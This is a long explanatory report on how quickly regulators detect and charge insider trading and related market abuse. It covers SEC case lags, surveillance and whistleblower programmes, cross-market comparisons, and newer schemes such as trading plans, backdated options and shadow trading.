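### What the 756 days measure

Press accounts of the options study often mention a delay of 756 days. In *Fortune*, Huddleston (2014), in *Study claims insider trading is more prevalent than previously thought*, reported that the SEC took that long on average to announce a lawsuit "from the start of an investigation". The figure comes from a draft by Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2014), *Informed Options Trading prior to M&A Announcements*. According to the draft's notes, it runs from the companies' takeover announcement, rather than the trade or the start of the investigation, to the SEC's first litigation release.

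The traders in those cases bought their options an average of 16 days before the announcement, so the case lag was about 772 days. The 2017 version added more cases, and the average delay after the announcement fell to 635 days for the same years. Traders in that version bought an average of 21 days ahead, so the case lag was about 656 days, or nearly 22 months.

Both averages are probably too short. In the 2017 version, the average was above 430 days for takeovers announced in each year from 1999 to 2011, then fell to 211 days for 2012 and 144 days for 2013. The most likely reason for the drop is that the researchers stopped collecting cases at the end of 2013, when slower investigations of recent deals were still open. Leaving out these censored cases makes enforcement look faster than it was.

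The SEC's figures start at the investigation. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2018, the agency took an average of 25 months from opening a matter to bringing an enforcement action, against a target of 20 months, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019). The agency filed 49 percent of its first actions within two years, short of its 65 percent target. Twenty-five months is about 760 days, so *Fortune*'s version looks right by coincidence. But the SEC's average covers every kind of case, including accounting frauds that may take much longer to investigate than a well-timed trade.

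More recent figures count the SEC's cases but don't measure how long they take. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 456 actions in fiscal 2025, down from 583 the year before, and closed 1,095 matters without bringing an action.

### From alert to charge

An investigation usually begins with a computer alert, which, like an odds-based alert in sport, doesn't prove abuse by itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers, runs a system called SONAR that looks for abnormal prices and volumes and matches them with company filings. Exchanges have similar systems. Aitken, Cumming and Zhan (2013), in *Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Insider Trading*, explain that alerts usually respond to patterns of trading, not single trades. Exchanges keep the details of their alerts secret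 so that traders can't design orders to avoid triggering them.

Next, investigators ask brokers who placed the suspicious trades. Unlike blockchain wallets, individual share accounts aren't visible to outsiders, but brokers know their customers. As in betting, a new account or an unusually large stake is a warning sign, and so is a customer's first purchase of options. A foreign bank can slow this step, because it may hold one account for many clients and local law may protect their names.

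The hardest step is often connecting the trader to a source. FINRA asks the companies for a chronology of the deal and a list of everyone who knew about it, including lawyers, bankers and printers. It then asks those people whether they recognise any names on a list of traders. Investigators also look for shared employers, schools and addresses. A tip that passes through three friends may leave no obvious connection between the first person and the last.

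Once the SEC authorises a formal investigation, its staff can subpoena phone, bank and email records and make people testify. Phone records can show that two people spoke an hour before a trade, but not what they said. Criminal prosecutors can also seek search warrants and wiretaps. Waiting for records, reading them and finding someone willing to cooperate can take many months.

Before recommending charges, SEC staff normally tell the person what they plan to allege and allow a written reply. The commissioners then vote on whether to sue. Some investigations remain open long after the reply.

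The measured length of a case depends heavily on which event is counted as its end. The SEC sued "unknown traders" the day after the takeover of the food company Heinz was announced in February 2013, in order to freeze a Swiss account that had made about $1.8 million on Heinz options. In October it named two Brazilian brothers as the defendants, and they agreed to pay nearly $5 million. The case took one day by the options study's measure, but about eight months if measured to the naming of the defendants.

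### Better data and paid tips

For decades, the SEC had to ask brokers for lists of completed trades, known as blue sheets. These lists left out cancelled orders, so they were of little use against spoofing. From the late 1990s, brokers also reported share orders to a central system, but without identifying the customers.

Before 2010, SEC investigators usually started with one company's announcement and looked for people who traded before it. After the SEC created a specialist Market Abuse Unit that year, many investigations started instead with people who repeatedly made well-timed trades before news. The unit's trader-based analysis also looks for groups who make the same trades. The approach helps most in catching careful insiders, whose individual trades may be too small to trigger an alert. It also flags honest traders who are good at their work, so investigators still have to find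 the source of a trader's information.

The flash crash of May 2010 showed how long regulators needed to reconstruct one day's trading. In July 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and options. Brokers began reporting to it in June 2020, eight years later, and the customer information system was not fully in force until 2024. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individuals' names, addresses and birth years, after critics warned about privacy and hacking. Investigators can still follow a customer code across brokers and then ask a broker for the customer's name. The trail doesn't cover futures, crypto tokens or event contracts.

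Tips can provide evidence of who told whom, which trading data lacks. The SEC could pay for insider trading tips from 1988, but in the first two decades it paid five people a total of less than $160,000. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 replaced that scheme with rewards of 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. By 2016 the new programme had received more than 14,000 tips, about 1,000 of which concerned insider trading.

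Patel and Putniņš estimate that the programme roughly tripled the detection rate for insider trading before earnings announcements. The rate was below 3 percent from 1996 to 2002, about 15 percent from 2003 to 2009 and about 35 percent after that. The estimated share of earnings announcements with insider trading fell from over 10 percent to below 5 percent.

The whistleblower programme probably doesn't deserve all the credit. The model compares the years before 2010 with the years after, so it can't separate the programme's effect from that of the Market Abuse Unit, which began the same year. Funding also mattered. The SEC's budget per listed company rose from $30,000 in 1996 to $150,000 in 2007, while the detection rate for takeovers rose from 5 to 30 percent, before falling to about 10 percent during the financial crisis. The data end in 2016, four years before brokers began reporting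 to the Consolidated Audit Trail, so they can't show whether the audit trail helped.

### When insider trading pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational person commits a crime if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. For insider trading, counting only money, the expected result is

G − p × F

where G is the profit, p is the chance of a charge and F is the total payment that follows one, including the profit handed back. In the options study, traders in cases from 1996 to 2012 made $1.08 million on average and paid $1.94 million. American law allows more, since the SEC can take back the profit and seek a penalty of three times as much, or $4.34 million in all.

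| Chance of a charge | Expected result, average payment | Expected result, maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | +$0.82 million | +$0.49 million |
| 28% | +$0.55 million | −$0.11 million |

At the average payment, the trade makes money unless the chance of a charge is above 56 percent. At the maximum payment, the break-even point is 25 percent, which lies between the two estimates of the detection rate. Whether the maximum payment is enough to deter insider trading therefore depends on which estimate is right.

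Insiders also risk prison and their careers. If the chance of being charged is 14 percent, the average trader would have to value those losses at more than $5.9 million for the trade to be a bad bet. At 28 percent, $2 million would be enough.

Smaller trades look much less attractive. Augustin and colleagues cite research on illegal share trading in which the median profit was $26,860 and the median penalty was $67,511. Even with a 14 percent chance of being caught, the risk of losing a career worth about $130,000 would make that trade a mistake, and a lawyer or banker may earn more than that in a year. People who make such trades probably underestimate the risk or don't make this calculation.

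Repeating the trade raises the risk of being charged. If each trade carries an independent 14 percent chance of a charge, five trades carry a 53 percent chance of at least one. Analysis that tracks individual traders should raise the risk further, because each successful trade makes the pattern clearer.

Evidence from other countries fits this arithmetic. Aitken and colleagues studied suspected insider trading on 22 stock exchanges from 2003 to 2011. A substantial improvement in surveillance (one standard deviation) was associated with 67 percent fewer suspected cases but 26 percent more profit per case. Better surveillance may deter people with little to gain but not those with the most valuable secrets. The researchers counted suspicious trading patterns, not proven offences, so some of the drop may also reflect insiders learning to avoid those patterns.

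Insider trading becomes more profitable on average if enforcers bring fewer cases. The SEC brought 60 enforcement actions of all kinds from April to June 2026, about 58 percent below its average for the same quarter in fiscal 2018 to 2025, according to Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026). That total doesn't show how far insider trading cases have fallen. But if the chance of a charge dropped from 28 to 14 percent, a trade that lost money on average at the maximum payment would become profitable again.

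## What made enforcement faster in some markets than in others?

Enforcement was usually fastest when prosecutors had a rule they were already willing to use and a company had both the evidence and a reason to hand it over. Scandals and bigger budgets also seem to have helped in some cases. But each of these causes has clear exceptions, and there are too few episodes to prove that any of them explains most of the differences.

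### Twelve episodes side by side

The table gives each delay in years from the first known abuse. Where the abuse may have started earlier, usually because the market had been open for some time, the table gives a range, with the upper end counted from the earliest plausible date. Nobody has dated the first British or Mexican abuse, so those two delays are minimums counted from when the law passed. The first case means the first public charge, except in cricket, where it means the life ban on Hansie Cronje.

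| Market and abuse | First known abuse (earliest plausible start) | Rule | First case | Working enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shares, insider trading | 1926 | 1942 (16 years) | 1961 (35 years) | About 1988 (62 years) |
| British shares, insider trading | Unknown | 1980 | 1981 (at least 1 year) | 2009 at the earliest (at least 29 years) |
| Mexican shares, insider trading | Unknown | 1975 | 2002 (at least 27 years) | Not shown |
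| American futures, spoofing | 2008 (1992) | 2011 (3–19 years) | 2013 (5–21 years) | Not shown |
| American futures, trading on an employer's secrets | 2013 (2011) | Already in force | 2015 (2–4 years) | Not shown |
| Baseball, the 1919 World Series | 1919 | Already in force | 1920 (1 year) | Not shown |
| American college basketball, point shaving | 1947 | Already in force | 1951 (4 years) | Not shown |
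| International cricket, selling information and fixing | 1994 | Already in force | 2000 (6 years) | Not shown |
| American sport since legal betting spread | 2022 (2018) | Already in force | 2024 (1.5–6 years) | Not shown |
| Crypto, insider trading | 2021 (2017) | Already in force | 2022 (1–4.5 years) | Not shown |
| Crypto, fake trading volume | 2018 (2013) | Already in force | 2022, civil (4–10 years) | Not shown |
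| Prediction markets, insider trading | 2025 (2020) | Already in force | 2026 (0.3–6 years) | Not shown |

Only the American and British share markets have reached working enforcement, and both took decades. Nobody has shown that enforcement changed how people behave in the other markets, so a comparison of all twelve has to rely on how long each took to bring its first enforcement case.

The newest markets look fastest partly because they are only a few years old. Polymarket opened in 2020, so no delay there could have exceeded six years by 2026. In recent markets, the first known abuse is also often the conduct in the first case, as with the soldier's bets on Maduro. If the earliest known abuse in American shares were the November 1959 sales in the Cady, Roberts case, the measured delay to the first case would be about two years instead of 35.

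### Was there a rule to use?

Spoofing is the best evidence that enforcement is faster when regulators have a law that fits the conduct. The CFTC seldom won cases under the old ban on manipulation, but it brought its first spoofing case two years after the ban on spoofing took effect. In crypto, wire fraud law let prosecutors charge Nathaniel Chastain and Ishan Wahi about a year after their first known trades.

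A case is very hard to bring without a usable rule, but having one is a poor predictor of how soon a case will come. Mexico banned insider trading 27 years before the authorities accused anyone of it. Japanese officials had a clause much like the American one but declined to use it against insiders. The rules that prosecutors applied to Polymarket bets in 2026 had been in force since before the site opened.

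Bhattacharya and Daouk surveyed the world's stock markets and found 49 countries that had an insider trading law but had not prosecuted anyone under it. A study of about 1,400 sanctions in seven jurisdictions, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading Penalties* (2016), found that Australia and Singapore have similar insider trading laws but impose very different sanctions.

Politics may explain why some governments enforce their laws sooner. Beny (2008), in *What Explains Insider Trading Restrictions*, compared countries between 1980 and 1999 and found that more democratic ones passed and enforced insider trading laws earlier. This held after she controlled for wealth, financial development and the legal tradition each country's law comes from. Left-leaning governments acted later than centrist and right-leaning ones.

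Mexico fits her finding, since its first accusation came two years after the party that had governed for seven decades lost the presidency. But many other things changed in those years. Democracy also can't explain the slow start in the United States, or the 28 years between Britain's first conviction and the earliest date for working enforcement there.

### Could outsiders see the trades?

Public records helped expose several crypto traders, such as Chastain and Avraham Eisenberg, within hours or months. Hidden abuse lasted longer, about four years in college basketball and two with Emmanuel Clase's pitches.

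But visible abuse could also go unpunished for years. Gotbit's founder described his business in the press five years before the charges, and Terry Rozier was indicted 31 months after the bets on him, although bookmakers noticed them at once.

Being able to see trades shortens only the time it takes to notice abuse. Finding out who placed a trade and what the trader knew takes other evidence, which private companies often hold.

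### Who stood to lose money?

Bookmakers lose money when a customer wins a rigged bet, so they have a reason to help enforcement. In the Porter and Clase cases, prosecutors brought charges within about four months of a bookmaker's warning. Prediction market exchanges also had a reason to help, because they feared losing their licences and political support.

Other private bodies slowed enforcement. Cricket officials and baseball's owners hid what they knew about fixed games, because fixing did them little harm unless the public heard about it. Once the public did, the same concern for their reputation made them strict, and baseball imposed life bans in 1921. The crypto exchanges that hosted fake trading volume often profited from it, and enforcement against it was among the slower cases in crypto.

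Of the six causes, this one fits the episodes best when stated precisely: enforcement comes sooner when the company that holds the records loses money from the abuse or risks its licence by ignoring it. Rozier's case is still an exception, because the bookmakers' warnings were not enough for the NBA to find a violation. The precise version also came from these same episodes, so their fit with it is weak evidence, and it needs testing on other markets.

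### Did it take a scandal?

Scandals preceded some of the changes, but they did not always bring quick action. Japan made insider trading an explicit offence the year after the Tateho Chemical affair, and Congress banned spoofing after a financial crisis. The bets on Maduro became a national embarrassment within days. But after the college basketball arrests of 1951, Congress took 13 years to pass a federal law against sports bribery. The case against the futures trader Arya Motazedi involved no public scandal and took about as long as the spoofing case against Michael Coscia. In other episodes the enforcers created the scandal, as when the case against Dennis Levine led to Ivan Boesky.

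Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*. They searched newspapers, histories and legal records in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015 and found 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations. Conduct counted as a scandal only if it was publicly condemned as wrong and caused an outcry. Most of the regulations concerned company accounts, but they also included investor protections such as rules on insider trading.

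Their lead-lag test, which statisticians call a Granger causality test, works as follows:

1. **Code each year.** For each country and year, record a 1 if the press uncovered at least one new scandal and a 0 if it did not. Do the same for new regulations.
2. **Summarise the recent past.** Work out the share of the previous three years that had a scandal, S, and the share that had a new regulation, R.
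3. **Predict new regulation.** Estimate how the chance of a new regulation this year depends on S and R together, allowing for income, inflation and lasting differences between countries.
4. **Swap the roles.** Use the same information to predict new scandals.

The model needs to include R because some countries write new rules all the time. If S still improves the model's predictions after allowing for R, scandals help predict regulation beyond what a country's habit of rule-making would predict.

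Countries were more likely to adopt regulations after scandals. A country that had a scandal in each of the past three years was about 6 percentage points more likely to adopt a regulation than one that had none. Overall, countries adopted at least one regulation in 21 percent of the years studied. A run of recent regulations raised the chance by about 13 points, so recent regulation predicted new rules better than scandals did. New regulation was also linked to later scandals.

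Scandals predicted regulation in only 14 of the 26 countries when each was tested separately. Across the whole sample, the link was significant only after 1945, and it disappeared after 1970. Regulators may have begun to react sooner by then, or there may have been too few years without scandals for the test to detect a link. Japan had only eight such years after 1970. For accounting scandals and accounting rules alone, the link held only in the simplest version of the model.

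The test also can't show that scandals cause regulation. A crash could both expose frauds and push legislators to act, so scandals could come before regulation without causing it. The link held when the study controlled for financial crises, but other shared causes could remain. The order of events within a single country can also be hard to interpret. Italy's scandals peaked in 1993 and two new rules followed in 1995, but the country had also adopted rules in each year from 1990 to 1992, so the 1995 rules may not have been a reaction to the scandals.

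The study's main limitation on the question of delay is that it dates the adoption of rules, not the cases brought under them, so Mexico would count as having responded in 1975. The study also does not measure how long a response takes. However, the results were similar when the researchers left an extra year or two between the scandals and the regulation, which suggests that many responses took several years.

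The legal historian Stuart Banner argues in *What Causes New Securities Regulation* that most major new rules in English and American markets since the 1690s came right after crashes. Parliament considered new restrictions after price falls in the 1720s, 1730s, 1740s, 1750s and 1770s, New York passed a law after the crash of 1792, and Congress acted after 1929. Faster coaches, the telegraph and the telephone gave speculators new advantages, but no burst of regulation followed them. Banner's explanation is that people always distrust speculators, but limits on trading lack support while prices are rising because too many voters are making money. He calls the pattern a trend with exceptions.

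One important exception is the SEC's first exchange case, in 1961. *Striking Regulatory Irons While Hot* (Shefrin and Statman, 2009) credits it to the leadership of the new chairman, William Cary. Cary thought insider trading was unfair, but he also knew that the agency depended on Congress and the White House for money. Insider trading cases interested the public, whose support could protect the agency's budget.

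Shefrin and Statman also describe a less flattering theory by Haddock and Macey. When insider trading is banned, executives can't trade on their companies' secrets, so Wall Street professionals are next best placed to profit from the news. According to the theory, executives accepted this because they gained something they valued more, a law that forces hostile bidders to reveal themselves early. Shefrin and Statman think the theory leaves out the public, which a determined official can mobilise.

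A scandal can also prompt regulation even if nobody understands what went wrong. According to the Cato Institute's *Wasting a Crisis*, the law professor Paul Mahoney argues that the accepted story of the 1929 crash doesn't match the data, and that the same pattern of crisis, story and regulation has recurred since. The institute generally opposes regulation, but his argument is a useful caution that scandals may help explain when governments act without showing whether they address the right problem.

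### Did the enforcer have enough staff and money?

The CFTC's budget grew by about 70 percent between 2009 and 2015, when it began to bring spoofing cases, which fits the idea that resources matter. Prediction markets don't fit this pattern, because the first American charges came in 2026, after the Justice Department had disbanded its crypto team and while the SEC was bringing far fewer cases than usual. However, public budgets leave out the exchanges' own investigators, who did much of the early work on prediction markets.

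*Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) compared the staff and budgets of securities regulators around the world. Earlier researchers, including La Porta and colleagues, had scored regulators on their legal powers and concluded that public enforcement did little for stock markets. Canada's securities regulators had nearly 39 staff per million people, and Spain's had just over eight. France scored high on legal powers, but its regulator's budget, relative to the size of the economy, was about a third of the average.

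Countries with better-staffed regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more new share offerings. The link was statistically significant in 19 of the 20 tests that used staff numbers, including tests that allowed for disclosure rules and investors' right to sue. Legal powers were a much weaker predictor, just as passing insider trading laws mattered less than enforcing them.

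A large market may lead a government to hire more regulators. One reader compared regulators to the clerks who register cars, since more drivers mean more clerks but hiring clerks doesn't make people drive. Jackson and Roe replied that people might well drive less if cars had no number plates and nobody carried insurance. They believe market size and the number of regulators affect each other, but their data can't separate the two effects.

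They also did not measure how quickly regulators brought cases. They note that Britain and the United States had similar resources but that American regulators imposed more public sanctions. *Public enforcement of securities market rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) comes closer to answering the question by following a single agency over time. Using SEC records from shortly after the Second World War to 2010, it found that a bigger budget led to more enforcement activity and better compliance by companies. More activity probably means an earlier first case, but the paper did not test that.

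Budgets also depend on scandals. Jackson and Roe point out that Congress cut the SEC's funding when share prices rose in the 1990s and increased it after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. An agency may therefore have the least money while a new kind of abuse is spreading and the most after the public has found out. This makes it hard to tell whether a case resulted from the scandal or from the increased funding that followed.

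### Did the conduct cross a border?

Foreign secrecy slowed some investigations. The SEC struggled to get evidence from Swiss banks until Switzerland made insider trading a crime in 1988. Navinder Sarao, who traded from Britain, was not charged until almost five years after the flash crash. In cricket, the bookmakers, players and boards were in different countries, and the Cronje scandal came to light only by chance.

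Several of the quickest cases crossed borders too. British prosecutors charged three Pakistani cricketers less than six months after the no-balls at Lord's. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, who allegedly used an offshore platform and a foreign vault, faced charges within four months. In both cases prosecutors could reach the suspects and some of the best evidence, which seems to matter more than where the bet was placed.

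Foreign governments can also speed up enforcement, as American pressure did in Switzerland. Hail and colleagues also found foreign influence over the longer run, with new regulation in Britain predicting later regulation in other countries, although the effect was about a third as large as that of a country's own past rules.

### How little twelve episodes can prove

Chance alone could make an irrelevant feature look like a cause of fast enforcement. Suppose six episodes are fast and six are slow, and a feature with no effect on speed is present in six of the twelve. It would appear in at least four of the six fast episodes 28 percent of the time, and in at least five of them 4 percent of the time. With six such features, the chance that at least one appears in four or more of the fast episodes is about 86 percent, and the chance that at least one appears in five or more is about 22 percent.

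The episodes are not independent, which makes it harder to identify why enforcement was faster in some markets. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought the first insider trading cases in both crypto and prediction markets, and almost every recent American episode involved wire fraud law. The possible causes also overlap. Polymarket had public trades, an existing rule, a company afraid for its licence and a national scandal, so it is unclear which of them made enforcement faster.

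The most serious problem with this comparison is that it includes only episodes in which somebody eventually brought a case. It leaves out markets where insiders have cheated for years without being charged, which would have the longest delays. Those markets might also have had rules, visible trades and well-funded regulators.

### When delay is a choice

The delay in futures markets before 2010 was partly deliberate, because Congress let merchants trade on their own secrets so that they could hedge. Henry Manne, an American law professor, thought company insiders should be allowed to do the same. In a 1966 book he argued that insider trading did no significant harm to investors, that it moved share prices towards their correct level, and that it was the best way for large companies to reward entrepreneurs. If he was right, the 35 years before the SEC's first exchange case should not count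 as a delay.

Forty years later, in *Insider Trading*, he asked why businesses had ignored the practice until regulators took it up. He reasoned that directors and large shareholders would have objected if they had thought it was hurting their companies. But many of the people who could have objected were insiders themselves and may have been making money from it. The shareholders who sold to them usually had no way of knowing they were trading with insiders.

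The claim about prices has some support. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta warn that enforcement could make prices less informative, because insiders trade on fewer secrets when the legal risk rises. It is unclear how much this matters. Uneasy Money's *Henry Manne and the Dubious Case for Insider Trading* (2018) argues that nobody has a good way to measure what society gains when a price reaches the right level slightly sooner.

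The argument about pay is weaker, because an executive can profit from a secret failure as easily as from a secret success. It also doesn't justify the profits of Wahi's brother or a soldier betting on a raid, neither of whom built anything. The fall in the cost of equity after a first prosecution suggests that investors do not share Manne's view.

A more modest case for delay is that regulators need time to learn what a new product does. Robertson, in *For Regulators, It's All About Timing*, gives three American examples:

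- **Exchange-traded funds.** These are funds whose shares trade on an exchange all day. The SEC let them in one at a time from the early 1990s and adopted a general rule only in 2019. The ordinary kind, which makes up most of the market, seems to have done little harm, so the long wait cost little.
- **Money market funds.** Savers use these funds, which date from the 1970s, much like bank accounts. Some observers warned early on that they could be dangerous in a crisis. When the danger became real in 2008, the industry was large enough to defeat strict new rules, and the funds ran into trouble again in 2020.
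- **Crypto.** The market operated in a legal grey area for 15 years and grew from nothing to more than a trillion dollars. Robertson thinks the SEC had the better legal argument when it finally cracked down, but that the industry would have found it much harder to object at the start.

She found no simple rule for when a product becomes too entrenched to control. Her argument for patience is about rules for new products. It gives prosecutors much less reason to wait when an employee sells his employer's secrets, because they already understand that kind of conduct.

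## Does enforcement stay caught up?

Enforcement rarely stays caught up for long. After American enforcers began winning insider trading cases, executives found ways to profit from secrets that those cases did not clearly cover. Some used trading plans that were supposed to prove their innocence, some backdated their stock options, and at least one bought shares in a company similar to his own. The first case against each method took between five and 22 years, depending on the method and the starting date. Enforcement can also weaken without new methods, as it did in 2025, when the SEC's case count fell to its lowest in at least 20 years.

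### Kane's cycle

The economist Edward Kane studied how banks got around their regulators. He described a repeating cycle, which he called the regulatory dialectic. In outline, following Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, it runs like this:

1. **Regulation.** Legislators or an agency restrict something profitable.
2. **Avoidance.** Firms lobby to soften the rule and look for ways to keep the profit while obeying its wording. They do this quickly and creatively.
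3. **Reregulation.** The agency works out what the firms are doing and adjusts the rule, which usually takes much longer.
4. **Renewal.** Firms start looking for a way around the new rule.

Regulation Q capped the interest American banks could pay on deposits. Money market funds were outside the cap, so savers moved their money there. Bank regulators might have liked to stop the funds' growth, but the SEC oversaw the funds and fought the attempt, according to Kane's *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*.

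A rule can also stop working without being changed. Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, gives a numerical example in which a rule forbids one firm to sell two products together. Making the products separately costs 10 in total. Making them together costs 8, but getting around the rule adds 3, for a total of 11, so firms obey. New technology then cuts the cost of joint production to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2, for a total of 9, so firms go around the rule.

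Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, also proposed that firms adapt faster than regulators, and that rapid change widens the gap because firms respond sooner and agencies later. His reasons were that agency heads serve short terms and face political limits that private managers don't.

Kane proposed this hypothesis to explain American banking in the 1960s and 1970s, and he did not measure how long each side took to respond across different markets. It also concerns avoidance, which means following the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. Kane distinguished this from evasion, which means breaking the rule. Most insider trading is evasion. Enforcers can often charge a new form of it under an old fraud rule, without going through the slow third step, so the cycle should move faster for prosecutors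 than for rule-writers.

### Trading plans

Executives receive much of their pay in shares and eventually want to sell some, but they often have inside information. In 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gave them a defence against insider-trading charges. An executive who held no inside information could commit to a schedule of future sales, and the sales could go ahead even if he later learned something important.

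The original rule required no waiting period between adopting a plan and making the first sale. An executive could also cancel a plan after learning good news, because cancelling a sale isn't a trade.

In 2009 the accounting researcher Alan Jagolinzer reported that executives' sales under Rule 10b5-1 trading plans tended to come before their companies did badly, and did better than sales by colleagues without plans. Many plans trigger a sale when the share price reaches a target, which would explain why sales followed price rises, but not why poor performance came next. A 2021 study by David Larcker and colleagues covered more than 20,000 plans and found the most suspicious results among those that began selling soon after adoption or consisted of a single sale.

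The SEC first sued over such plans in June 2009. Its complaint against Angelo Mozilo, the head of the mortgage lender Countrywide, covered sales under plans he had adopted in late 2006, along with other alleged misconduct. He settled the next year. The agency did not tighten the rule until December 2022, when it made directors and officers wait at least 90 days before their first sale and certify that they held no inside information.

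The new conditions took effect on February 27, 2023. Two days later, prosecutors charged Terren Peizer, the founder of the healthcare company Ontrak. The Department of Justice's *Former Chairman and CEO of Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced* calls the case the first insider trading prosecution based exclusively on trading plans. Peizer had sold more than $20 million of Ontrak shares between May and August 2021, according to Singh (2026), *SEC drops insider trading suit against ex-healthcare executive pardoned by Trump*.

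According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the SEC said Peizer set up his second trading plan minutes after Ontrak's chief negotiator told him that a customer would probably end its contract. The customer ended it six days later, and Ontrak's shares fell by more than 44 percent. A jury convicted Peizer in June 2024, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison a year later.

Prosecutors did not need the 2022 changes, because a plan adopted with inside information had never been a valid defence. But their 90-day wait would have made his second plan useless, because the bad news came within a week.

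### Backdated options

Boards often pay executives in options to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the award. Suppose a board awards options on June 30, when the shares trade at $50, but dates the paperwork June 1, when they traded at $30. Each option is worth at least $20 immediately, while shareholders believe it will pay only if the price rises. A company could do this lawfully if it disclosed the backdating and accounted for it properly, but many companies hid it, which made their accounts false.

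In 1997, the economist David Yermack found the first statistical sign that the timing of executives' awards was odd. He studied 620 awards to chief executives of large American companies and found that the companies' shares beat the market by more than 2 percent over the next 50 trading days. He suspected that the awards were timed to come just before good news.

Erik Lie offered a different explanation in 2005, after studying almost 6,000 awards made from 1992 to 2002. Share prices tended to fall before unscheduled awards and rise afterwards. Part of that pattern came from movements of the whole stock market, which no executive could have foreseen. Lie concluded that someone must have picked at least some of the award dates after the fact.

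The *Wall Street Journal* publicised the problem in March 2006. In July the SEC and prosecutors charged former executives of Brocade, a maker of data storage equipment. In August they charged three former executives of the software company Comverse over a scheme that had allegedly begun in 1991. Comverse's founder fled to Namibia and did not plead guilty until 2016.

The first of these cases came 15 years after 1991, but much of the abuse had probably ended before enforcers arrived. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required executives to report option awards within two business days, starting in August 2002. Lie and Randall Heron found that the suspicious price pattern became much weaker after that date and disappeared for awards reported within a day, but persisted among companies that reported late. The short deadline left executives little hindsight to use, so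 they had little opportunity to develop the new workaround that Kane's cycle would predict.

### Shadow trading

News about one company often moves its rivals' share prices. An insider who can't safely trade his own company's shares may therefore buy shares in a similar company, a practice called shadow trading. The law professors Ian Ayres and Joseph Bankman wrote about this kind of substitution in 2001, 20 years before the SEC brought its first shadow trading case.

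In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Within minutes he bought call options on Incyte, another maker of cancer drugs, whose shares rose when the deal became public. He owed no duty to Incyte's shareholders, so the SEC argued that he had misappropriated Medivation's information. Medivation's policy barred employees from using its confidential information to trade in "another publicly traded company".

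The SEC sued Panuwat in August 2021, one day short of five years after his trade. A jury found him liable in April 2024. The judge fined him $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* (2026). That was three times his profit. The judge also permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company, according to Patterson Belknap, a law firm.

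Of these three methods, shadow trading comes closest to Kane's avoidance, because there is a serious argument that Panuwat broke no rule. Medivation's policy went on to list collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat says that the list was complete and didn't include Incyte, whose drugs treated different cancers from Medivation's. At the appeal hearing on June 11, 2026, one of the three judges called the SEC's reading a "stretch" and another was sceptical of several of Panuwat's arguments, according to Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). Akin thought that Panuwat could at most win a new trial. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*.

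### Were the later delays shorter?

| Abuse | Starting event | Outsiders describe it | First case | Years from start | Years from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading in shares | Cliff Mining purchases, 1926 | 1934, in Congress | 1961 | 35 | 27 |
| Backdated options | Alleged Comverse scheme, 1991 | 1997 | 2006 | 15 | 9 |
| Trading plans | Rule takes effect, October 2000 | 2009 | June 2009 (SEC suit), March 2023 (criminal) | 9 (SEC), 22 (criminal) | Under 1 (SEC), 14 (criminal) |
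| Shadow trading | Panuwat's trade, 2016 | 2001 | 2021 | 5 | 20 |

Every later abuse led to a first case sooner after it began than the original offence did, probably mainly because the hard legal work was already done. None of these cases needed a new statute, and the SEC could use theories that the Supreme Court had settled by 1997.

The five years for shadow trading understate the SEC's delay, however, because they count from Panuwat's trade, which is only the first that anyone caught. Others had surely thought of such trades by the time Ayres and Bankman published. Individual cases did not get faster either. In 1961 the SEC punished Robert Gintel two years after his trades. Peizer was charged 22 months after his first sales, and Panuwat after five years.

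### When enforcement disappoints

Some research suggests that enforcement doesn't always reduce violations. *Do Insider Trading Laws Work?* (Bris, 2005) studied 4,541 acquisitions in 52 countries and found that insider trading became more common and more profitable after a country began to enforce its law. Harsher laws did more to reduce insider trading.

Bhattacharya and Daouk quote one of Bris's explanations, that prosecutions scare off most insiders and the few who remain earn more. That explains the larger profits better than the greater frequency. Some of the remaining increase may come from how insider trading is measured. A study of thousands of takeovers has to infer insider trading from market activity before each bid. Other research that Bhattacharya and Daouk cite found that more analysts follow companies once enforcement starts, and analysts' correct guesses can look like insider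 trading. A country may also begin prosecuting because insider trading is already getting worse.

Bhattacharya and Daouk found that the cost of equity rose in emerging markets with an unenforced law. Their argument rests on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by cheating but all do worse when everyone cheats. In an invented example, two insiders each get 3 if neither trades on secrets and 2 if both do. If only one trades, he gets 4 and the other gets 0.

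- **No law.** Trading pays better whatever the other insider does, so both trade and get 2.
- **An enforced ban.** Neither trades, and both get 3.
- **An unenforced ban that one of them obeys.** The honest insider gets 0, which is less than he had with no law at all.

The argument applies only when the forbidden act also protects the person who does it. Trading on secrets, for example, partly protects an insider from other insiders. The argument wouldn't apply to a ban on pollution, because polluting doesn't protect the polluter.

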